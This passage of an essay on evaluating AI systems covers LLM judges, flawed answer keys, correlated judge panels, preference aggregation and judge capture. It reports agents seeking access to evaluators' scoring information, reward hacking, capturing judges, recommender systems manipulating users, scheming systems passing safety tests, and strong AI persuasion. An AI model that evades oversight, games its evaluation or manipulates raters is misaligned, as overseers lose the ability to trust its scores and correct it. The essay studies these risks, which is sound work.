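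The 21 judges each ruled on 2,482 cases, and roughly 92% of their about 52,000 verdicts were right. They wrongly flagged fewer than 8% of the acceptable answers, but there were so many acceptable answers that false flags far outnumbered correct ones.

Even a much better judge would have this problem. Suppose 100 of 100,000 answers are failures, and a judge catches all of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It raises 100 correct flags and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its flags are correct. If the company then fixes half the failures, that figure falls to about 5%, even though the judge is just as accurate as before.

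Rohlfs and colleagues chose a judge model for each kind of failure and rewrote most of the rubrics, usually so that only clear or pervasive failures counted. For 16 of the 21 kinds of failure, they also ran the judge several times and kept a flag only if every run produced it. After these changes, 43 of the judges' 88 flags (49%) were correct.

Running the judges repeatedly didn't remove their systematic errors. A flag from the judge that looked for incomplete answers counted only if all five runs raised it, yet all 20 flags that remained were false. Requiring unanimity can also hide real failures. If a judge catches a certain failure 90% of the time and its runs are independent, all five runs will catch it only 59% of the time.

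Rohlfs and colleagues checked for this with 570 deliberately obvious failures, and the new set-up caught every one. That is reassuring about severe failures but is weak evidence about borderline ones. The improvement from 0.6% to 49% is also somewhat uncertain, because they tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases and audited the earlier flags partly by fixed rules but the later ones entirely by hand. Still, the judges clearly became more useful, because they found more real failures and left the analysts about one forty-fifth as many flags to read.

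Rare successes cause a similar problem. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. Three people judge each result as a "reasonable client" would, spending 11.4 minutes on average, and the majority decides. The judges agreed 94.4% of the time. But when the index appeared, they accepted the best agent's work on only 2.5% of projects, and two judges who each accepted a random 3% would also agree about 94% of the time. So the high agreement doesn't show whether the judges recognised the same good work.

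A small rate of false passes could also have distorted those first scores. If an agent really succeeded on 1% of projects and the judges passed 1.5% of its inadequate work, it would have scored about 2.5%, and most of its apparent successes would have been false passes. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2. The same rate of false passes would account for less than one percentage point of that score.

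However, the rate may have changed. *Remote Labor Index* predicts that judges will agree less as the agents' work becomes more complex, and suggests using judges with more experience and giving them more time.

### When the model is right and the key is wrong

Shen and colleagues' method treats the human labels as correct, which can be a serious mistake for difficult questions. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists at Yale and elsewhere to review six popular physics tests. Across four of the tests, they reviewed 250 questions where the grader had rejected every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They found that the model was at fault in only 12 cases. The question or its reference answer was faulty in 143, and the grader had rejected a correct answer in the other 95.

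In one case, the problem was to find the tension in a rope around three balls, each of weight P. The model's answer was P/(3√6) and the answer key had √6P/18. These are equal, but the grading program compared how the expressions were written and gave the model no credit. In another case, the question did not specify which of two conventions to use for a magnetic material, and the resulting energies differed by a factor of four.

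In the other two tests, the physicists checked questions regardless of how the model had answered. They found 51 faulty questions or answers and seven errors by the model. Across all six tests, 19 of the 308 problems were errors by the model.

After Ansari and colleagues corrected the materials or left out the faulty questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's average scores on the three tests written by experts rose sharply.

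| Test | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark, on the theory of solids and liquids | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt, on research-level physics | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The first rise is partly due to the physicists looking for faults only among questions the model had failed, which can raise a score by itself. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 questions, and ten of the questions it passed and ten of those it failed are faulty. Leaving out all 20 faulty questions gives 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. Leaving out only the ten it failed gives 60 out of 90, or 66.7%.

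CMT-Benchmark gives better evidence, because the physicists kept 49 of its 50 questions and the answers were graded the same way before and after their review. For CritPt, Ansari and colleagues didn't have the official answers, so the physicists worked out their own. Before the physicists had repaired any of the wording, GPT-5.6 Sol already scored 82.6% on the 56 questions they reviewed. The original score came from all 70 questions, but the 14 missing ones probably don't explain most of the gap.

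Experts can also make mistakes on problems they wrote themselves. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. They at first thought that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had got several wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had contributed those problems, they learned that the experts' solutions contained subtle errors. Astra's answer was right in each of these cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

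Checking worked here because each answer is an independent fact, so an expert could redo the calculation. But a disagreement prompted the check. If Astra had made the same mistake as an expert, their answers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to look. Such a match is unlikely to happen by chance because the answers are numbers that are hard to guess. It is more plausible if both mistakes had the same cause, and some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems.

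Two of the problems also left a convention open, and Chandra and colleagues adjusted the key to accept the AI agents' choices. This seems fair, although it means they settled part of the key after seeing the answers.

Some questions have no answer key to correct. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) uses 82 open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics. Every evaluator judged that Astra solved the most, but the paper lists as a limitation that evaluators may share errors, so their agreement doesn't show how often they wrongly accept or reject a solution. The paper suggests looking for other evidence, such as a formal proof or a calculation that someone else has reproduced.

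### The verdict that a system is safe

Before releasing a powerful AI system, a developer has to combine the results of many tests into one judgement about whether it is safe. Some developers hope that AI agents will eventually do much of the research behind this judgement. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute argue that this could go badly wrong even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

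1. The research should produce an *overall safety assessment*, which estimates the probability that the next AI system isn't *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal.
2. Making this estimate involves fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.
3. Training agents on human approval will therefore leave mistakes in their research, especially mistakes that human reviewers don't notice.
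4. Nobody can safely find these mistakes by releasing the system to see whether it does something terrible.

Therefore, the agents could produce a convincing safety assessment that is wrong, and developers could release a dangerous system because of it.

Premise 2 covers only some fuzzy tasks. It is hard to specify what makes something a picture of a bus, but people recognise one easily. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with harder judgements, such as how much an honesty test on today's model shows about a more capable one. Researchers often disagree about these judgements, as they did about the proposals in *TASTE*.

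Combining the evidence is another such task. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next system isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. A worked example shows how much this could matter. Suppose scheming is as likely as not at first, a safe system would pass all ten papers' tests, and a scheming one would have an independent 50% chance of passing each. If the system passes them all, the probability that it is scheming falls to

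1 / (1 + 2¹⁰) ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and that a scheming system would then pass every test. The probability that a scheming system passes all ten is 0.9 / 2¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.101, so the probability that the system is scheming is

0.101 / (1 + 0.101) ≈ 9%

This is about 90 times higher, although all ten papers may have reported their results correctly. An eleventh paper based on the same theory would hardly change this figure.

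People who combine research by humans face the same difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse with AI agents, because copies of one model share their training and can produce far more papers than people can review carefully. Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested.

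Recursive reward modelling and debate might help with parts of an assessment, if people judge those parts better than the whole. But some parts will still be fuzzy, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that neither method has a good way to combine probabilities whose errors are related. In the prime-counting debate, a false total implied that at least one of the two halves was false, but a safety assessment can be wrong even if every part is right, because someone may have combined the parts incorrectly.

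Premise 4 is there because flawed judgement hasn't stopped other sciences. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, but experiments and Einstein's special relativity led them to give up the idea. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* argues that alignment research lacks safe feedback from outcomes. Researchers trying to make a model more capable can often test an idea, see whether it works and adjust, but they can't safely do this with a system that might cause a catastrophe.

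Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is more hopeful about automation. In the essay *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that developers only need an AI researcher that is about as good as people at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than having to align a superintelligence directly. People would still understand the AI researcher's work because alignment research is their own field. If people could eventually work out how to align a superintelligence, such a researcher could too.

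Leike also thinks that much of the work doesn't depend on fuzzy judgement. Researchers can already measure progress in several areas, for example by having one AI system try to provoke bad behaviour in another. An agent that lacks good judgement about which ideas to pursue could try many and repeat the most interesting experiments. Leike accepts that errors shared between models are a worry, but expects people to keep evaluating the important results as automation increases.

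Some evidence suggests that AI agents can do useful alignment research on measurable problems. Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that agents reduced ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy, and that their best methods beat ideas from experienced researchers. The methods also worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

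Joe Carlsmith makes a similar case in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He separates empirical alignment research, which resembles normal science, from conceptual research, which people may have to evaluate mostly by thinking about it. Since people have a good record of evaluating normal science, he suggests automating empirical research first and using it to find better ways to evaluate conceptual research.

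This is a good answer to the claim that automation can't get started, but it is less convincing about the overall assessment. Researchers already knew how to measure the ten failures in Anthropic's study, while an overall assessment has to estimate the risk from failures that nobody has measured. Repeating an experiment also won't help if every run relies on the same false theory. Leike admits that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025 despite working on them for much of the year.

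Another reply concerns premise 4. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, AI progress has been more gradual than some people feared, so researchers have been able to learn from one model before building the next. Bowkis and colleagues would agree that this helps while mistakes are recoverable. The disagreement is about whether developers will have learned enough by the time they build a system whose failure they couldn't undo. A record of safe releases is weaker evidence than it looks if the earlier systems were too weak to do much damage.

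Nobody can correct an overall safety assessment with the formula for test scores, because there are no known outcomes from which to estimate how often such assessments are wrong. Bowkis and colleagues propose practising on questions with known answers. Agents could take over the notes and code of a finished research project whose results they haven't seen, or predict groups of events that tend to happen together. One team could also use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while a second team tries to find them.

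## When judges disagree

Without an answer key, the easiest way to check a judge is to ask another one. If they disagree, the next step depends on why. Suppose some judges pass a chatbot's answer to a question about a medicine and others fail it.

| Source of disagreement | Example | Effect of a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | One marker misreads the dose | Usually corrects the mistake, if the markers slip independently |
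| Different information | One marker has read a new trial of the medicine | Helps if most markers know enough, but can outvote the only one who has read the trial |
| An unclear rule | The markers must pass "safe" answers, and some think this requires a warning to see a doctor | Selects the more popular reading of the rule |
| Different values | Some markers want blunt facts and others want reassurance | Shows which preference is more common |

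In the first two cases, a vote can bring the group closer to an independent fact, though talking may work better, since the marker who has read the trial could tell the others about it. When the rule is unclear, there may be a fact about what its author meant, and the vote is some evidence of it. If the author never considered the question, the vote only settles how to apply the rule from now on. When the markers differ in their values, a vote counts preferences, and there may be no further fact to find.

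The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also separates raters' mistakes from real differences in preference, as when one user likes a detailed answer that another finds too long. Real differences seem to be more common. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied two collections of human ratings. Raters clearly disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of roughly 10,000 pairs in one collection and 24% of roughly 12,000 in the other. The researchers labelled the causes of a sample of these disagreements from each collection, often finding several for one pair. Different tastes in length contributed to 38% of the sampled disagreements in the first collection and 44% in the second, while errors in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%.

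About a fifth of the disagreements involved a request with more than one reasonable interpretation. One user asked a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the chatbot as a robust and scalable server, and the other displayed a command prompt. A rater could prefer either without making a mistake.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Cohen's κ, which Norman and colleagues preferred to plain agreement, measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. If two judges each pass 90 of the same 100 answers and give the same verdict on 90, their plain agreement is 90%. Chance would produce 82% agreement at those pass rates, so κ is about 0.44.

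| | Second judge passes | Second judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| First judge passes | 85 | 5 |
| First judge fails | 5 | 5 |

If they had passed answers at random at these rates, they would both have passed 81% and both have failed 1%, so they would have agreed on 82%. Therefore

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

This κ is much less impressive than the 90% agreement rate because the judges often disagree about which answers to fail. Of the 15 answers that at least one judge failed, both failed only five. If each judge had passed half the answers and they had still agreed on 90%, κ would have been 0.80. Comparing κ between tests with very different pass rates is therefore risky.

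We can't tell from a low κ why judges disagree. For the two collections Zhang and colleagues studied, a version of κ that gives partial credit for near misses was only 0.27 and 0.39. Many of the raters apparently just had different tastes, though a developer might conclude from these scores that they were careless. Even the cause of a disagreement is partly a matter of judgement. When three of the researchers labelled the causes of the same disagreements, their κ was 0.59 for one collection and 0.58 for the other.

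### Condorcet's theorem and shared mistakes

The best argument for using several judges comes from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct, when each member is independently right with the same probability, above one half. The majority of an odd-sized group then becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and this probability approaches certainty.

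With three judges who are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

Five such judges would be right 94.2% of the time.

The independence condition is hard to meet. Judges who vote in secret can't influence each other, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that their votes can still have common causes, such as the same witness, the same training or the same hot courtroom. If one judge is wrong because a witness lied convincingly, the others are probably wrong too.

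Suppose all judges make the same mistake on 10% of questions and err independently on the rest. A majority vote can then be right at most 90% of the time, however many judges there are. If each judge is right 80% of the time overall, a majority of three is right about 87% of the time and a majority of five about 89%. Adding more judges can raise accuracy by only about one more percentage point.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) therefore proved a more modest theorem, that large groups do better than small ones but can still be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia's version assumes, roughly, that questions judges tend to get right are more common than questions they tend, just as strongly, to get wrong. Adding judges makes the majority more reliable on the first kind of question and less reliable on the second, and under this assumption the gains outweigh the losses. The assumption is reasonable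 for many tasks, but training can undermine it by making misleading answers more common.

### How many votes a panel of AI judges is worth

Correlated errors explain why larger panels of AI judges often disappoint. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of n judges, a standard approximation for the number of independent votes they are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When ρ is 0, ten judges are worth ten votes. When ρ is 1, they are always wrong together and are worth one.

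Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, built juries by asking one model for its verdict several times. On LLMBar, a test with deliberately misleading answers, errors within their Qwen3 juries had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Five votes with a correlation of 0.95 are worth about 1.04 independent votes. For MiniMax models, the correlations were 0.66 to 0.71.

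With the smallest Qwen3 model as judge, one vote was right 46.3% of the time, a jury of three 47.5% and a jury of five 48.2%. The extra votes changed little, but this is an odd test of Condorcet's theorem because the model was right less than half the time, so five independent votes would have reduced its accuracy to about 43%. Yang and colleagues' wider comparison is more useful. Across their same-model juries, predictions that assumed independence were typically wrong by 8 points on LLMBar and 9 on another test, while predictions that used the measured correlation were wrong by less than one point. The latter had an advantage because the researchers estimated the correlation from the juries' own votes. Juries of different models also did worse than independence would predict.

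In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent votes. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

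Kohli also found that the best single judge did about as well as the panel on these items and better on two similar tests. But a developer without an answer key wouldn't know which judge was best. The nine judges averaged 67.5%, so the panel still did better, on average, than a judge picked at random. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

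The correct answers in Kohli's test were the majority verdicts of 100 people, who sometimes disagreed strongly. If people split 55 to 45 and all nine models side with the minority, the test counts nine shared errors, even though the models may have found a reasonable second reading. Unclear questions could therefore explain some of the correlation, but probably not all of it, since Kohli got a similar result, two effective votes, on a test of choosing the better of two answers.

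The most accurate judges may have the most similar errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with known labels. The models come from three different companies, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Together, the three were worth about 1.4 independent votes, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time.

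A panel of six leading models and five smaller ones was worth 3.8 independent votes, but its majority was right only 91.5% of the time. The smaller models made different mistakes, but also more of them. On 300 pairs about safety, where the leading models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the three leading models. So independence is useful only if the additional judges are accurate enough, and a developer should test the accuracy of the whole panel.

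Ignoring correlation between votes can also make a comparison between two AI systems look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues had ten judges vote on samples of 100 pairs, each containing a good answer and a worse one. In 28% of the samples, the good answers came out significantly better only if the researchers treated all 1,000 votes as independent. That conclusion was true here, but if two systems were equally good, the same error would often make one appear significantly better.

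Combining judges helps more when they look for different things. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) used ten judges with separate rubrics for qualities such as truthfulness and clarity. The best single judge explained 35% of the variation in overall ratings, the average of all ten explained 50%, and a trained combination explained 58%. The overall ratings came from a language model playing characters such as a professor and a child, so it is unclear how well this method would predict people's ratings.

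### Unclear rules, and a judge that contradicts itself

Adding judges can't make a vague rule clear. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes GPT-4 controlling an imaginary lift under Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. After hearing that a deadly virus had put the city in lockdown, GPT-4 locked a couple in the lift to keep them safe. It later decided that keeping them there might do more harm than good, and released them.

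He et al. asked five models whether real chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution. For 20 of the rules, the models were not unanimous in more than half the conversations. Because one dissenter is enough to prevent unanimity, a modest amount of disagreement can produce this result. If each of the five models independently departed from the usual verdict 13% of the time, they would not be unanimous about half the time. But for the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the models were not unanimous in more than 85% of conversations.

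Disagreement usually fell when the researchers told all five models to interpret the rule the same way, such as narrowly or broadly. But narrow and broad readings sometimes lead to opposite verdicts. If each instruction makes the judges agree more, we can't infer from their agreement which reading the rule's author intended.

A single judge can also interpret a rule in two ways. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton study, tested six models on 500 conversations, using 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. Each judge considered every rule separately and then all 57 together. If breaking any rule counts as breaking the set, a judge that finds one rule broken should also find the set broken.

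In one conversation, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The chatbot replies that it is generally considered safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that the reply broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it was shown only that rule, but found no violation when it was shown all 57 rules, including that one.

The judges contradicted themselves in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when given two rules, and in 40% to 80% when given all 57. They judged rules differently, and nearly always more leniently, when the rules were part of the full set. The contradictions didn't come from errors in combining verdicts, because a judge's overall verdict almost always matched its verdicts on the individual rules in the same response.

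Liao and colleagues worry that this could turn strict rules into soft ones. But judges may also be too strict when they consider only one rule. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of acceptable answers under each rule, and its errors were independent across rules, it would flag 68% of acceptable answers at least once when checking 57 rules separately. Many of the biggest differences were in rules about style, such as "Be warm", where a judge seems likely to be too strict. The Model Spec has no answer key, so we can't tell from the rates alone which verdict was wrong.

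Individual cases can be clearer. On the project's website, Liao and colleagues describe a chatbot that tells a user who is "a bit buzzed" to take the wheel from a drunker driver. When GPT-OSS-120B checked the relevant rule alone, it judged that this might encourage illegal behaviour. Given all the rules at once, it decided the chatbot was encouraging safe behaviour. The lenient verdict looks like a mistake, since the chatbot could have told them both not to drive.

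Making the judges go through the rules one by one before giving an overall verdict reduced contradictions for three models and increased them for two. Training worked better. After Liao and colleagues rewarded Gemma-4-31B for giving overall verdicts that matched its single-rule verdicts, its contradiction rate on new conversations fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. They could equally have trained it to make its single-rule verdicts match the overall one.

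A model also rewrote the rules to make them clearer. Two of the rewritten sets removed the contradiction in 17.8% and 21.4% of conversations and introduced a new one in 4.0%. Both sets stated which rules take priority and when exceptions apply. Courts also read a law's provisions together, so it isn't necessarily a mistake to interpret a rule in light of the rules around it. But courts usually explain how one provision affects another, while these judges changed their interpretation without saying so.

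### How preference training counts votes

A clearer rule won't help if raters understand it the same way but want different things. A reward model still has to give each answer one score, without knowing which rater made which choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard preference learning then ranks answers by *Borda count*. This voting rule scores an answer by how often people prefer it to each alternative, averaged over the alternatives.

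Suppose three raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and two other raters rank them B, C, A. The Borda count gives an answer two points for each first place, one for each second and none for third.

| Answer | Raters who prefer it to each alternative | Average | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 60% | 6 |
| B | 40% over A, 100% over C | 70% | 7 |
| C | 40% over A, 0% over B | 20% | 2 |

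B wins, although three of the five raters prefer A to B, because of how the reward model learns. It predicts each choice from the gap between the two answers' scores, and it fits the choices best when every answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the scores rank the answers by their actual wins.

In this example, if A's score is 0, the best fit gives B about 0.31 and C about −1.24. The model therefore predicts that a rater will prefer B to A 58% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. B's score is higher than A's because every rater preferred B to C.

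The theorem assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers is equally common, and a reward model that can fit any set of scores. Real training only approximates these conditions, but the result still shows that combining raters' choices amounts to using a voting rule, whether or not the developer meant to choose one.

B may be the better compromise, since two raters put A last and nobody puts B last. The result's dependence on C, which no rater puts first, is more troubling. If the developer leaves C out of the comparisons, A wins by three votes to two.

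Raters can also have an incentive to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If the three who favour A pretend to rank the answers A, C, B, then A wins with six points, against five for C and four for B. A rater would have to know the other rankings to do this reliably, but an organised group could manage with a good guess.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose reading about the grants costs 80% of users one point of benefit and gives the other 20% fifty points. The average effect is

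0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2

so including the information does far more good than harm. But four fifths of the comparisons go against it, and training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. The paper proves that no method can always recover average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Asking people how strongly they feel would provide the missing information, though it would also reward those who exaggerate.

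### Should disagreement be averaged, represented or decided?

**Averaging** is the most convenient approach, because training needs a reward and an average gives everyone some influence. But someone has to decide what to average. In the Pell Grant example, averaging the raters' choices removes the information that averaging the benefits would keep. An average can also hide disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when raters were split as when they agreed, even if the training data included every rater's choice.

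A reward model can represent disagreement among raters by giving each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to do this and tested them on data where some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without telling the models which instruction a rater had followed. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. One of the new models did so 32% of the time using its average score, but only 13% using the low end of its range. It judged helpfulness about as well as the ordinary model. Using the low end amounts to giving a veto to whichever group objects most, which makes sense for dangerous requests but not for choosing a poem.

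A chatbot can represent disagreement by describing several reasonable views, by adopting whichever view the user asks for, or by giving different answers in proportion to how many people hold them. An AI judge may undermine this by picking a side. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) asked five models questions such as whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends. On matters of taste, GPT-4o was neutral 75 percentage points less often when it compared arguments for the two sides than when it answered for itself, even though it could declare a tie. It may have chosen the better-written argument rather than the conclusion it preferred, because it was told to judge qualities such as helpfulness and depth. Even so, a chatbot trained on such verdicts could learn to take sides.

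Sometimes there is no way to represent both views. If half the raters want a chatbot to comply with a request and half want it to refuse, it has to do one or the other.

**Deciding by a fair procedure** means accepting an outcome because of how people reached it. Jury theorems can't justify this, because they assume there is a correct answer. A fair procedure can be worth following even if there isn't one, for instance because everyone affected had an equal say. Anthropic tried something like this in its Collective Constitutional AI project, which He and colleagues describe. About 1,000 American adults proposed over 1,100 principles and cast more than 38,000 votes, and the developers kept principles with enough support within the different opinion groups. Other researchers have asked people to choose rules for AI without knowing how the rules would affect them, which made the participants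 more concerned about fairness and the worst-off.

He and his colleagues object that these exercises lack the safeguards of real lawmaking, such as elections, judicial review and a public record that later interpreters can consult. Participants in Anthropic's project made some unserious or harmful proposals, such as "The AI must protect its existence at all costs." The developers sensibly filtered the proposals, but this also gave them considerable power over the result.

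Someone also has to choose between averaging, representing and deciding, and it is hard to find a neutral judge for that. If the five raters in the earlier example voted on which voting rule to use, the three who favour A would presumably choose a simple majority and the two who favour B would choose the Borda count, so the vote would just repeat their disagreement about the answer. They might do better to choose the rule before seeing any answers, when nobody knows whom it will favour. In practice the developer usually chooses, often just by using the standard method of fitting a reward model.

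The developer also has to decide which disagreements are about values. Radharapu and colleagues include whether Adam and Eve were historical figures in their list of questions without a consensus, but they accept that people may disagree about whether such questions belong there. A chatbot can treat the question as a matter of outlook by presenting both answers as reasonable, or as a matter of fact by giving a single answer. Some users will think either choice is a mistake.

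## When the judge comes under the influence of the judged

A judge can also be *captured*, meaning that its verdicts come to depend on what the party being judged, or another interested party, wants. Economists speak of regulatory capture when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control, and the same can happen to a rater, an AI grader or a testing company. An AI system wants an outcome in this sense if its training or instructions push it towards that outcome.

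### Mistakes, reward hacking and capture

Suppose the scorer in Hart's game records a run that the batsman never completed. If the scorer blinked, he made an honest mistake that he would have made whichever team was batting. If he has a poor view of the far end of the pitch and the batsman has learned to turn back early there, the batsman is exploiting an existing flaw in the scoring, which is the equivalent of reward hacking. But if the batting side has bought the scorer drinks all week and he now gives them the close calls, they have captured him.

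An AI system could also affect its evaluation without influencing the judge, by persuading whoever sets the scoring rule to relax it or by gaining control of the system that reports the scores. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents under evaluation in July had sought access to information about how evaluators scored them.

Two comparisons help to identify capture:

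- Show the judge the same piece of work before and after the contact. Reward hacking changes the work and leaves the judge as they were, so the verdict on old work stays the same. Capture can change it.
- Keep the facts the same and reverse what the interested party wants. A captured judge's verdict tends to reverse too.

Neither is enough alone. A marker who has taken a training course will mark old essays differently, and a debater who knows a judge's weaknesses may be able to win either side of a case.

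Suppose a marker fails an essay for giving a wrong date, and the writer shows her a document proving the date right. She changes the mark, and will mark other essays differently too. Her verdict depends on the evidence, which would have been the same even if the writer had wanted the opposite verdict, so this isn't capture. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) similarly distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them.

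A bad argument is harder to classify. Suppose the writer convinces the marker of a false date with a confident lecture and an invented reference. If she would have fallen for this at any time and forgets it before the next essay, the writer has only exploited an existing weakness. If she keeps marking by the false date, he has changed her judgment. An AI judge that developers don't update usually starts each case afresh, so critics that sway it with bad arguments in debate training are reward hacking. People remember what they have read, so a bad argument can also affect a human judge's later decisions.

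The third case is a user who rates a chatbot's replies for a year and comes to prefer its style, so that she now marks down plainer replies she used to like. This is capture if training rewarded the chatbot for her approval and it learned to cultivate this taste, even though nobody planned it. It is closer to habit if she would have grown used to any chatbot's style, though the habit still favours whichever company reached her first. Unlike the false date, her new taste may not be an error.

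### When changing the judge pays

Most training methods assume that the person giving the rewards stays the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They write the reward for an action a as R(a, θ), where θ is everything about the person that affects the reward they give, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can then both earn a reward and change θ, which changes the rewards for later actions.

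In one example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy videos or leave him alone. Bob rates the first video at −100, but watching it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates the next one at +100. If we count leaving him alone as 0, the total for five recommendations depends on whether Bob rates them by his original views or his new ones.

| Whose standard counts | Five conspiracy videos | Leaving Bob alone |
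|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −500 | 0 |
| Bob at the time of each video | −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 500 | 0 |

Recommender systems that learn from clicks collect each rating at the time. After n videos, such a system has earned

−100 + 100(n − 1)

This is zero after two videos and positive from the third on. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert Bob, even though he would have refused at the start.

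If only Bob's final standard counts, converting him is worthwhile from the first video. Carroll and colleagues think RLHF is closest to this case, because a rater judges an answer after reading it, and flattery, an authoritative tone or a convenient omission can sway the rater before then. The comparison is loose when developers fit a reward model once and leave it unchanged, since the policy can't influence it. But the reward model may already have learned to reward flattery from earlier ratings.

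Using Bob's original standard protects him here, but it would not if the developer had recorded his preferences while he was a conspiracy theorist. The system would then keep him one and pull him back if he changed his mind. Serving someone's original preferences can also change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he had it. A system that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one even after he came to hate it.

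We can't tell from the numbers which standard is right. Suppose the videos were instead morning runs, which Bob hated the first time and loved afterwards. Every figure in the table could stay the same, but many people would now side with the later Bob. We could ask what he would endorse on reflection, as Irving and Askell suggest for alignment in general, but we would still have to decide who may influence him while he reflects.

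Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious for many uses. The most cautious lets a system influence a person only if every version of that person would like the result at least as much as inaction. This would protect Bob from the conspiracy videos but also rule out the runs. Having the system plan only one or two steps ahead would remove the incentive to convert him, but it can encourage clickbait, which gets clicks now but loses the user's trust later.

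### How easily AI systems change people's minds

Carroll and colleagues show when influence would benefit a system, but the system also has to be capable of it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a persuader. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing.

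The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them another 4.6 points. The AI systems also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a fundraising task for Save the Children, AI systems increased the average donation by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

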